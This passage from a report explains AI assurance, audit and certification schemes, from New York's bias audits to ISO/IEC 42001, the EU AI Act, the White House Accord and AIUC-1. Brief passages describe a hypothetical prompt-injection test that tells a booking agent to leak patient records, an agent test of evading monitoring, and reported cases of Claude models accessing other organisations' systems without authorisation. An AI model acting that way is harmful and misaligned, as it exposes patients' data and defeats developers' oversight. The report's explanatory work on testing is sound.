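This makes the "bias audit" an odd kind of audit. The city specifies what to measure but not what result is acceptable, so the auditor cannot determine how far the tool meets the criteria, which ISO's definition requires. Accountants would probably call the work "agreed-upon procedures", and Brundage and colleagues would call it a third-party evaluation. The law does set criteria for the employer, who must publish the audit and notify applicants. Complying with Local Law 144 means only that the employer has met these requirements, but a reader may think it means the tool has passed a fairness test.

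The published ratio also omits much that an applicant would want to know. It does not show why the two rates differ. If a larger share of the men were qualified for the job, an accurate tool could produce the same 0.60. The ratio also does not show whether the tool chooses good staff, since picking applicants at random would give a ratio close to 1. The audit need not cover age or disability. Employers who use the same vendor's tool may pool their data, so the figures may mostly describe people who applied to other employers. Because no law requires employers to disclose how biased their human recruiters are, an applicant cannot tell whether asking for a human decision would help.

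The ratio is also less reliable for small groups. If the tool had screened only 20 men and 20 women, and selected six men and four women, the ratio would be 0.67. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.83, past the threshold. The city's rules therefore allow auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures, but members of the smallest groups may learn nothing from the audit.

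### What employers published

*Null Compliance* reports that 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about any missed audits, which turned up two more.

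Only 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit, and 13 had published a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the results apply more to professional jobs than to jobs in shops or warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

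The figures don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software and only one of them be subject to the law. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Of the 26 who replied to the researchers, 23 said that it did not.

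When an employer has published nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, has decided that its tool is out of scope, or has no such tool. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this problem. One company told the researchers that it used these tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. To an outsider, that company would look the same as one hiding a bad audit.

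The audits that did appear were very favourable. The 18 employers had published 13 different reports between them, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8. The reports omitted about a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

Employers probably published the good results and kept back the bad ones. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with Local Law 144 for *Auditing Work*. *Null Compliance* reports that auditors in these interviews said many of the tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers had a reason to decline, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them for discrimination. A discrimination case can cost much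 more than a single violation of the law, which costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have just stopped using the tool. This evidence doesn't prove that employers hid bad results, but that explanation is more plausible than nearly all the tools being fair.

Groves and colleagues conclude that the law has not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it does not define key terms clearly. More audits have appeared since. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. They searched differently from the Cornell students, so the two totals do not show how fast compliance grew, and nobody knows how many audits there should have been.

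### The state's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of how well New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the department had found one possible violation and that the state's auditors, who reviewed 32 companies, found 17 that it had missed.

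DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. The Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, adds that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, which is much the same difficulty the students had.

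The Comptroller's audit led to 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting reports that the department committed to adopting most of them. Better enforcement should catch some of the violations that were visible to the state's auditors. It will do less about employers who publish nothing because, according to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative or demand documents.

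The law itself appears not to have been amended. *Artificially Inevitable* (New York City Public Advocate, September 2026) still describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. On 5 October 2026 the City Council held a hearing on ten other AI proposals, which included definitions of terms such as "chatbot" and "AI advertisement". In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected that several of the proposals would make businesses comply with standards that nobody had yet defined.

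## What certification, conformity assessment and accreditation are

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets requirements specified in advance. Certification is an independent body's formal statement that it does, and accreditation is a similar statement about that body. New York's bias audits differ from conformity assessment because they report a figure but don't require the tool to reach a particular value.

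The definitions come from ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), the vocabulary that also distinguishes first, second and third parties. It calls any statement that something has met its requirements an "attestation", and gives it a more specific name depending on who makes it.

| Who makes the statement | What it is about | ISO's term |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Its own product, process or organisation | Declaration |
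| A buyer or other user | Something it has an interest in using | None |
| An independent body | A product, process, person or organisation | Certification |
| An accreditation body | A body that tests, inspects or certifies | Accreditation |

An audit is an investigation, and certification is a statement that may follow it. A certificate can also be based on laboratory tests without an audit. Conformity assessment includes auditing, testing and certification, and it can end in a finding that the product does not meet the requirements. According to ISO, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee.

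### From selection to surveillance

ISO divides conformity assessment into a sequence of functions: selection, determination, review, decision, attestation and surveillance. There is no performance standard for chest X-ray software, but suppose one required it to detect at least 85% of lung cancers in patients referred by GPs.

A certifier would first select what to examine, which might be version 4.0 of the vendor's software, 100 X-rays of GP patients who turned out to have lung cancer, and a few thousand X-rays of patients who did not. The next step, determination, means finding out the relevant characteristics, here by running the software on those images. Suppose the software marks 88 of the 100 cancers.

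Someone then reviews whether the selection and testing were good enough to support a conclusion. In this case they may not have been, because software that detects only 82% of cancers would still find 88 or more out of 100 about 7% of the time. A careful reviewer might therefore ask for more X-rays. If the reviewer is satisfied, the certifier decides that the vendor has demonstrated conformity and issues a certificate, which is the attestation.

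Surveillance means repeating some of this work to keep the certificate valid. For example, the certifier might test version 4.1 a year later and suspend or withdraw the certificate if the software no longer reached 85%.

### The chain behind a certificate

If the hospital doesn't know the firm that issued a certificate, it must judge the firm instead of the software. Accreditation is meant to solve this problem. For AI, the most developed example is accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.

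| Who | What they do | The standard they follow |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Write the standard | Their own procedures |
| An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) | Assesses certifiers | ISO/IEC 17011 |
| A certifier, such as BSI | Audits companies and issues certificates | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| The certified company | Runs its AI work | ISO/IEC 42001 |

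"ISO-certified" means that a body other than ISO has issued a certificate against an ISO standard, since ISO does not certify anyone. Accreditation bodies have no higher authority of the same kind above them. They assess one another under international agreements that also help certificates gain acceptance abroad. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report from two European standards bodies, describes accreditation as "the last level of public control" in the system.

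A certifier can work without accreditation, since ISO's definition of certification does not require it. An unaccredited certifier's certificates may be sound, but no outside body has checked that its auditors are competent and impartial. Accreditation also covers only particular activities. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for BSI is 34 pages long and had reached its 191st issue by April 2026. A buyer who sees that a certifier is "UKAS-accredited" should therefore check that the accreditation covers the standard named on the certificate.

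### What a management system is

A management system is the set of connected policies, objectives and processes that an organisation uses to run some part of its work. An AI management system covers the work of providing, developing or using AI. The management system isn't software, although an organisation may use software to keep the records.

The X-ray vendor's management system might include a policy on which medical uses the vendor will support, a procedure for assessing risks to patients, and a manager who is responsible for both. It would also include the rule that engineers must retest every update on 2,000 stored images, the vendor's internal audits, and the meetings at which its directors consider the results and decide what to change.

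ISO (2023) wrote 42001 for organisations of any size and type, so both the hospital and the vendor could seek a certificate. The standard requires an organisation to set up, maintain and keep improving an AI management system, but it does not set a minimum detection rate or any other passing score for a model. The organisation sets its own objectives, so a vendor with modest objectives can meet the standard.

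The organisation also writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving out any that ISO suggests. This document determines what the certificate covers, so two companies with the same certificate may have rather different controls.

### How the certification audit runs

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation board uses to examine certifiers, sets out detailed rules for them. In stage 1 of an audit, the certifier reads the company's documents to learn how it has designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe by interviewing staff, watching people work and examining a sample of records.

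If the auditors find a major nonconformity, the company must correct it and the certifier must verify the correction before granting a certificate. If this takes more than six months from the end of stage 2, the certifier must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier need only accept the company's plan for correcting it, so a company can receive a certificate with known minor nonconformities.

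The auditors recommend whether to certify, but someone else at the certifier must make the decision. This helps guard against auditors who have grown friendly with a client or do not want to admit that they missed something. It does not remove the certifier's interest in keeping a paying customer.

A company may tell the certifier beforehand that it will not show the auditors certain confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can do an adequate audit without that material, and if it can't, it must postpone the audit. The rules do not require the certificate to mention what the auditors did not see.

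The hospital would probably not learn this from the audit report either. Accountants write an assurance report for its users, but a certifier gives its audit report to the client and normally keeps the contents confidential. Anyone who asks can learn whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is. To learn what the auditors found, the hospital would have to ask the vendor for the report, ideally before signing a contract.

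### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

Bodies that certify any kind of management system follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025).

Some of these rules concern independence. A certifier may not advise its 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits, whatever those audits are called. Its auditors can point out a fault but cannot recommend a specific solution. These rules would prohibit the arrangement in the UK government's recruitment example, where the auditor who found the bias then helped the developers fix it.

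Other requirements concern auditors' competence. According to NABCB, each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience related to AI. Auditors must also complete 24 hours of relevant training and have experience of auditing management systems. Until the end of 2027 at the latest, the team leader may have gained the required experience in audits of information security instead of AI.

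These requirements seem reasonable for checking whether a company follows its procedures. They are less reassuring for judging whether its tests of a model are any good, which someone with one year's experience of AI might find difficult. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and the client's particular uses of it, and it can bring in technical experts. How well the tests are judged therefore depends heavily on who is on the team, which the certificate does not show.

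### Where UKAS accreditation stands

UKAS developed its accreditation for 42001 through a pilot. Around September 2025, UKAS reported that seven certifiers were close to finishing the process and 12 more had applications under way. Its assessors were watching certifiers audit clients in the UK, the US, China and India.

BSI was the first to obtain the accreditation, in November 2025. LRQA has also obtained it, and so has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). By March 2026, American and Dutch bodies had also accredited BSI for the same work (BSI, 2026). The pilot has ended. UKAS now accepts applications and carries out assessments as part of its normal operations, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* page.

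In August 2026 UKAS also accredited PECB (2026) to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems, at a time when the UK government wants to make AI assurance more of a profession. A PECB certificate concerns a person's competence, so it might help an employer hire an auditor, but it is not evidence about any company the auditor examines.

### What a 42001 certificate covers

ServiceNow, a business software company, publishes the scope of its certificate, which covers only the management system that supports its AI products, in the company's roles as a producer and provider of AI. The scope is "in accordance with the statement of applicability, version 1.0", dated 22 August 2025. A customer would need to see that statement to know which controls the auditors examined.

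An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an independent body audited a company's AI management system, within a stated scope, and concluded from a sample of evidence that it met the standard. It does not mean that any particular model is accurate, safe or unbiased, or that the company complies with the law. ISO notes that this kind of audit is not a legal compliance audit.

The rules for certifiers are meant to keep people from mistaking a certified management system for a certified product. Every certificate must include a notice that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. The X-ray vendor could state in a leaflet that it has a certified management system, if it named the standard and the certifier. It could not put the certification mark on the software or imply that the software was certified.

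Publicity about the standard sometimes overstates what it can do. When UKAS announced BSI's accreditation, it described 42001 as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent" and in line with good practice, which no management system can ensure. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, was more precise when it announced its own certificate in January 2025. It said the certificate covered "our AI management system" and was independent validation that the company had a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks.

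Anthropic obtained that certificate six months before 42006 came out and ten months before UKAS accredited its first certifier for this work. The accreditation behind the certificate must therefore have come from another body, and the original audit could not have followed the final version of 42006's AI-specific rules. Anthropic has also released new models since that audit. These releases do not invalidate the certificate, because the auditors examined how the company manages its models, not the models themselves.

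The certificate is still some evidence about the models. A vendor that tests each update and investigates complaints is more likely to notice when its software gets worse. If the vendor has made an 85% detection rate one of its objectives, the auditors should also look at whether it met that objective. But they would normally rely on the vendor's records, and they would have no reason to ask about the detection rate if the vendor had never set an objective for it.

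A buyer who wants independent evidence about a product needs another kind of assessment. Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI launched schemes in October 2026 for high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management. A product certifier can use an existing 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work, but it still has to examine the product.

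### Who assesses high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessment for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act’s conformity assessments* (2025) divides these into systems that play a safety role in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, and systems used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment and education. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cyber security. A system that meets them receives a CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe.

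Who carries out the assessment depends on the system. A "notified body" is an outside organisation that a national government has designated to do this work. Under the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, the main routes are:

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education and most other sensitive uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
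| AI in regulated products | Whoever the existing law on that product requires, which is often a notified body |

When the provider does the assessment itself, the Act calls the procedure "internal control". The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and compares its technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems. It also checks that how it designed the system and how it plans to monitor it match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. No outsider needs to be involved, so this is conformity assessment without certification.

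A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, can obtain the data used for training and testing, and can run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. A notified body would normally assess the X-ray software, because European medical device law already requires this for software that helps doctors make a diagnosis.

Unlike New York, the EU sets requirements that software for ranking job applicants must meet, but it lets the vendor decide whether the software meets them. An employer in Europe who sees a CE mark on such a tool could easily assume that an independent body had approved it. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

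There are good reasons for internal control. The provider knows the system best, and there may not be enough qualified notified bodies to examine every recruitment tool in Europe. BSI was still being evaluated for designation under the Act when it announced its first accreditations for 42001. A provider that signs a false declaration also risks penalties. But those penalties deter only a provider that expects an authority to check, and New York's experience suggests that authorities can miss a lot.

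For regulated products, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that a classification based on existing product laws does not adequately consider the risks specific to AI. They also question whether some of the procedures are suitable for assessing AI systems. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which might be expected to favour more outside assessment. Their criticism is still plausible, because legislators designed many of these procedures for physical products, whose dangers may have little to do with how an AI component fails.

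General-purpose systems are also difficult to assess, because an assessor needs to know what a system is for. ChatGPT, for example, has thousands of uses. A lawyer quoted by ICAEW asks what happens if a business uses ChatGPT to sort a batch of CVs. It is unclear whether the full set of high-risk requirements would apply, or who would be responsible for meeting them.

### Harmonised standards and the timetable

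The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify what that level is. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. These are European standards, developed at the European Commission's request, that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal.

Providers do not have to use these standards, but those that do gain a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume a system meets the legal requirements covered by the standard unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Following a standard on risk management, for example, would not create any presumption about accuracy. A provider that uses another method has to show for itself that its system meets the requirements.

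The standards are late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for them, adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, wrote in February that they were aiming to publish by late 2026. A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it. A 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity unless the Commission cites 42001, even if European bodies adopt the text as a European standard.

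The delay affects providers differently. A provider of face recognition cannot choose internal control until harmonised standards exist, so it has to go to a notified body. A provider of recruitment software can use internal control with or without the standards. Internal control is weakest without them, because the provider judges its own product against words like "appropriate" and no outsider checks its judgement.

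The lack of standards was also one reason for changing the timetable. The Act originally applied the high-risk rules from August 2026 to sensitive uses and from August 2027 to regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to, at the latest, December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The proposal was still going through the legislative process when ICAEW wrote about it that December. Many guides to the Act give the original dates, so the current text of the law is a more reliable source for a provider's deadline.

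### Certificates are static, but AI systems change

A common objection to certifying AI is that the software may change after it is assessed. The X-ray vendor releases about 60 updates a year, so by the end of a three-year certificate the software could be about 180 versions newer than the one assessed. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), based on interviews with experts in fields such as aerospace and medical devices, suggests making certification schemes adaptable and continuing to monitor what they certify.

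Certification under 42001 includes some of this. NABCB lists surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third. At each surveillance audit, the certifier must review changes, complaints and the faults it found last time. The company must also report without delay anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard, such as a new owner or the loss of key technical staff. The certifier can respond with an audit at short notice. If the company has failed seriously or persistently, the certifier must suspend the certificate, which makes it temporarily invalid.

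This reply is fairly good for the management system. A procedure for testing updates can stay the same while the software changes, and an auditor can check every year that the vendor still follows it. But the visits can be more than a year apart. The first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and the second can take place at any time in the following year. A vendor certified in January 2026 could have its first visit that June and its second in December 2027. In those 18 months it would release about 90 updates, and the auditors would look at only a few of them.

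The reply is much weaker for a certificate about a product. If a certifier has tested version 4.0, its result may not apply to version 4.1, and testing all 60 updates a year would be slow and expensive. The AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". A system that keeps learning in use does not need one for changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered. This is sensible if the provider can predict how the system will change and has shown that it will remain safe. If the system's behaviour is hard to predict, the provider may be tempted to describe the expected changes so broadly that almost nothing counts as substantial.

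Surveillance of the vendor may also miss changes elsewhere. The hospital might replace its X-ray machines, or GPs might start referring younger patients, and the software could become less accurate even if its code stayed the same. The vendor would have nothing to report to its certifier, and its certificate would remain valid. Only someone checking the software's results at the hospital would be likely to notice.

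## Cases that test the boundaries between the terms

Assurance, audit and certification give different answers to six questions:

| Question | Assurance | Audit | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks? | Anyone who has evaluated the evidence, including the developer | An auditor who is not responsible for the thing audited | An independent body |
| About what? | A system or an organisation | A system or an organisation, within a stated scope | A product, process, person or organisation, within a stated scope |
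| Against which criteria? | Any stated benchmark, even one made for the purpose | Criteria or claims that someone stated beforehand | Specified requirements, usually from a published standard |
| With what output? | Anything from an email to a formal conclusion | Findings and a conclusion | A statement that the requirements are met |
| For how long? | It varies | The date or period that the auditor examined | Usually until an expiry date, if later checks go well |
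| With what consequence? | None in particular | The organisation normally has to respond to the findings | The holder can advertise the certificate, and can lose it |

Audits are a kind of assurance, and certifiers often use them, so the terms overlap. Some services are also labelled with one term but do work that fits another.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The two-page Accord covers frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent external "auditor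 or evaluator" should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord gave no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force had met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

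| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet as a committee and check compliance |
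| None | Finish the audit |

An auditor who starts a month before the standards are ready could spend that month interviewing staff, reading logs and learning how the controls work. But without criteria there can be no findings, so this work is not yet an audit. Accountants would have trouble accepting it as an assurance engagement, because the IAASB's rules require them to establish first that the criteria will be suitable.

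The companies could solve this by giving the auditor existing criteria. Most of the six have published safety policies for their frontier models, and an auditor could already check whether a company follows its own policy. The Accord itself would be harder to use. It says that companies should monitor their models, but a company could satisfy that by reviewing every conversation or only one in a million. The Accord is more definite that companies should ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An auditor could check this against a company's incident records, some of which would reflect badly on the company. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

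The words "or evaluator" also allow the companies to comply without an audit. An evaluator might have an AI agent try 500 times to get past a company's monitoring, and report that the agent succeeded 40 times. This test needs no standard and might be more useful to the board than an audit against a weak standard, but the evaluator would not have said whether 40 successes are acceptable.

The problem will remain after 31 January because the standards are internal. One company might require itself to monitor all of its AI agents and another only a tenth, and both could get equally favourable reports. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly complains that the Accord doesn't define which auditors are qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman,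 which sells AI assurance and would probably gain from rules that kept out less qualified competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, states this motive openly, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. Both auditors are right about the gap, despite their commercial interest in closing it.

Checking whether a new control works reliably also takes time, because the auditor needs records of it in use. On 1 February an auditor could check that the control exists, but one who wanted three months of records would have to wait until May.

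The Accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so a hospital that buys a model from one of the six companies may never see the findings. The companies' only firm promise for the end of December is to appoint an auditor, which could lead to a proper audit but isn't itself an audit.

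### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering for companies that sell AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination, which accountants have long carried out on technology companies, with certification to AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC launched in 2025. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, calls the result an "assurance certification", which makes it sound like one thing. The six questions show that it is two:

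| Question | SOC 2 report | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks? | A licensed accountant | AIUC |
| About what? | Controls over a company's information systems | An AI agent that the vendor has selected, and the controls around it |
| Against which criteria? | The AICPA's Trust Services Criteria | AIUC's own standard, with more than 50 controls |
| With what output? | A report containing the accountant's opinion | A certificate |
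| For how long? | A past date or period | The next 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months |
| With what consequence? | Customers read it and decide what to do | The vendor can advertise it and buy AIUC's insurance |

The SOC 2 part is an accountant's report. Licensed independent accountants use the Trust Services Criteria to assess these controls (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). The company also has to describe its own system, and the AICPA has separate criteria for that description (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). In a "Type II" examination, such as DuploCloud's (Trend Hunter, *DuploCloud Completes Its SOC 2 Type II Examination*), the accountant assesses both the design of the controls and how well they operated over a defined period.

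A SOC 2 examination results in a report with an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, not a certificate, though people often call such companies "SOC 2 certified". If the accountant finds serious failures, the opinion is qualified or adverse, but the company still has a SOC 2 report, whereas a company that fails certification receives no certificate. A customer who asks only whether a vendor has a SOC 2 report could therefore get a truthful "yes" from a vendor whose controls failed.

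Accountants add to the confusion by calling SOC 2 an "attestation", a word that in ISO's vocabulary also covers certificates.

The AIUC-1 part of the joint offering is a certificate, although it includes an audit. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against the standard. Schellman collects evidence and writes reports. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes similar work by BSI, which it calls an "Operational Controls Audit". The same accountancy firm could therefore do both parts, giving its own opinion in the SOC 2 report and supplying evidence for AIUC's certification decision.

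Suppose the X-ray vendor adds an AI agent that reads GPs' referral letters and books CT scans. The accountant might check whether, between July 2025 and June 2026, the vendor promptly removed former employees' access to patient records. AIUC might test for "prompt injection" by hiding an instruction in a referral letter that tells the agent to send out another patient's records, then seeing whether the agent follows it. The hospital would want both results, since neither could replace the other. It would still need other evidence of whether the agent gets patients their scans sooner.

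The vendor partly determines what the certificate covers. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The vendor might submit the booking agent and leave out another that answers patients' questions. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and effects on society, the categories that depend most on judgement, so a buyer should also ask what AIUC tested there.

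The date of a certificate also matters. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide, says that the certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if technical tests take place at least every three months. The certificate doesn't show whether those tests took place, so Zeltser recommends asking for the latest retest. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to the audit firm Sensiba, so two vendors certified nine months apart may have met different requirements.

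AIUC-1 is an unusual certificate because one company, AIUC, writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance to certified vendors. For ISO/IEC 42001, separate bodies write the standard, issue the certificates and accredit the certifiers. Schellman calls itself an "accredited" AIUC-1 auditor, which means that AIUC approved it, whereas its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 came from ANAB, an outside accreditation body. AIUC's founders argue that they have a reason to be strict, because claims on certified agents would cost AIUC money. That reason holds for the agents AIUC insures, but not when a vendor takes the certificate without buying insurance.

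The boundary between the two halves may move. The AICPA is consulting on new Trust Services Criteria until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026), and KPMG expects the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI. If the changes do cover AI, accountants may start to examine some risks that only AIUC tests for now, though their reports still would not be certificates.

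### Government tests before release

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test new models, sometimes before companies release them. In late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, the two jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models tasks in areas such as biology, hacking and software development, compared the results with those of earlier models, and published reports. The tests had no pass mark, and neither model received a certificate.

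This kind of test is assurance in the broad sense. The institutes measure something, compare it with a benchmark and tell the developer, and sometimes the public, what they found. But if a new model completes 18 of 40 hacking tasks and the previous one completed 12, the comparison shows only that the new model is better at hacking, not whether 18 is too many. Brundage and colleagues would call this an evaluation, because the institute has not assessed the developer against a claim or standard that it could fail to meet.

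The same result could become part of something more like an audit. Suppose the developer's safety policy promised extra safeguards for any model that completed more than 15 of the tasks, so that completing 18 would trigger them. If the developer made that comparison, the government would have supplied evidence for a first-party assessment. If a government institute made the comparison itself, checked whether the safeguards were in place and reported that they were missing, it would be doing most of what an auditor does.

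The six questions are hard to apply to tests that outsiders cannot see. On 9 September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump about the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urges the administration to publish the framework and objects to a confidential process. Governments have good reasons to keep test questions private. Questions about biological weapons could help someone trying to build them, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model on the answers. But the government could still say who does the testing, which risks the testers examine and what happens afterwards.

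Without that information, readers would probably take an announcement of testing as a sign of approval. A developer could truthfully announce that a government institute had tested its model before release even if the institute had found the results alarming.

### BSI's algorithm auditing and dataset testing

BSI, the British standards body, is also a large certifier and offers a service called "algorithm auditing and dataset testing". Tim McGarr, who leads BSI's development of the AI market, says in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) that BSI typically calls its work "conformity assessment" rather than AI assurance. He divides conformity assessment into testing, which covers products such as medical devices, and certification, which covers organisations.

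Under that division, examining an algorithm or a dataset is testing, even though the service has "auditing" in its name. The division defines certification more narrowly than ISO does. It also no longer describes BSI's own services well, because the schemes BSI launched in October 2026 cover more than management systems.

The service is conformity assessment only if the client asks whether something meets a requirement specified beforehand. The X-ray vendor might give BSI the 10,000 images it used for testing and ask what they contain. BSI might report that 38% came from women and 4% from people under 40. These findings describe the data, but they aren't conformity assessment because no one has specified a requirement. If the vendor instead asks whether the dataset includes at least 1,000 images from each of the five makes of X-ray machine that its customers use, BSI is assessing conformity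 and can answer yes or no.

Even if the dataset met the requirement, it would not be certified in the usual sense, because the vendor chose the requirement and another vendor might choose 200 images from each machine. ISO's definition of certification doesn't say who must write the requirements, so BSI could perhaps issue a formal statement and call it a certificate. A test report would be less misleading, because it would lead the hospital to look for the figure.

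A vendor could hold a BSI certificate for its management system, a BSI test report on its data, and an AIUC-1 certificate for which BSI did part of the work. The vendor could truthfully describe all three as "assessed by BSI", but a hospital could not tell from those words whether BSI had examined the company, the data or the agent.

### The argument over labels

The case for keeping the terms apart is that people rely on each kind of work differently. A purchasing department can use a certificate as a filter, dropping bidders that lack it without reading further. It can't do that with an audit report, because a finding that one hospital considers trivial may be decisive for another. If a vendor describes a set of findings as a certificate, a hospital may skip the reading it most needs to do. In Desai's account of how this could happen, an evaluator agrees to test within a narrow scope and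 issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

Labels and descriptions that claim too much are easy to find. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, announced that its AIUC-1 certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely". A certificate can show only that the agents met the standard's requirements when they were tested. Fieldguide also says that Schellman conducted the certification, but Schellman says that AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate. If a company that sells to auditors can blur who issued a certificate and what it shows, other companies will too.

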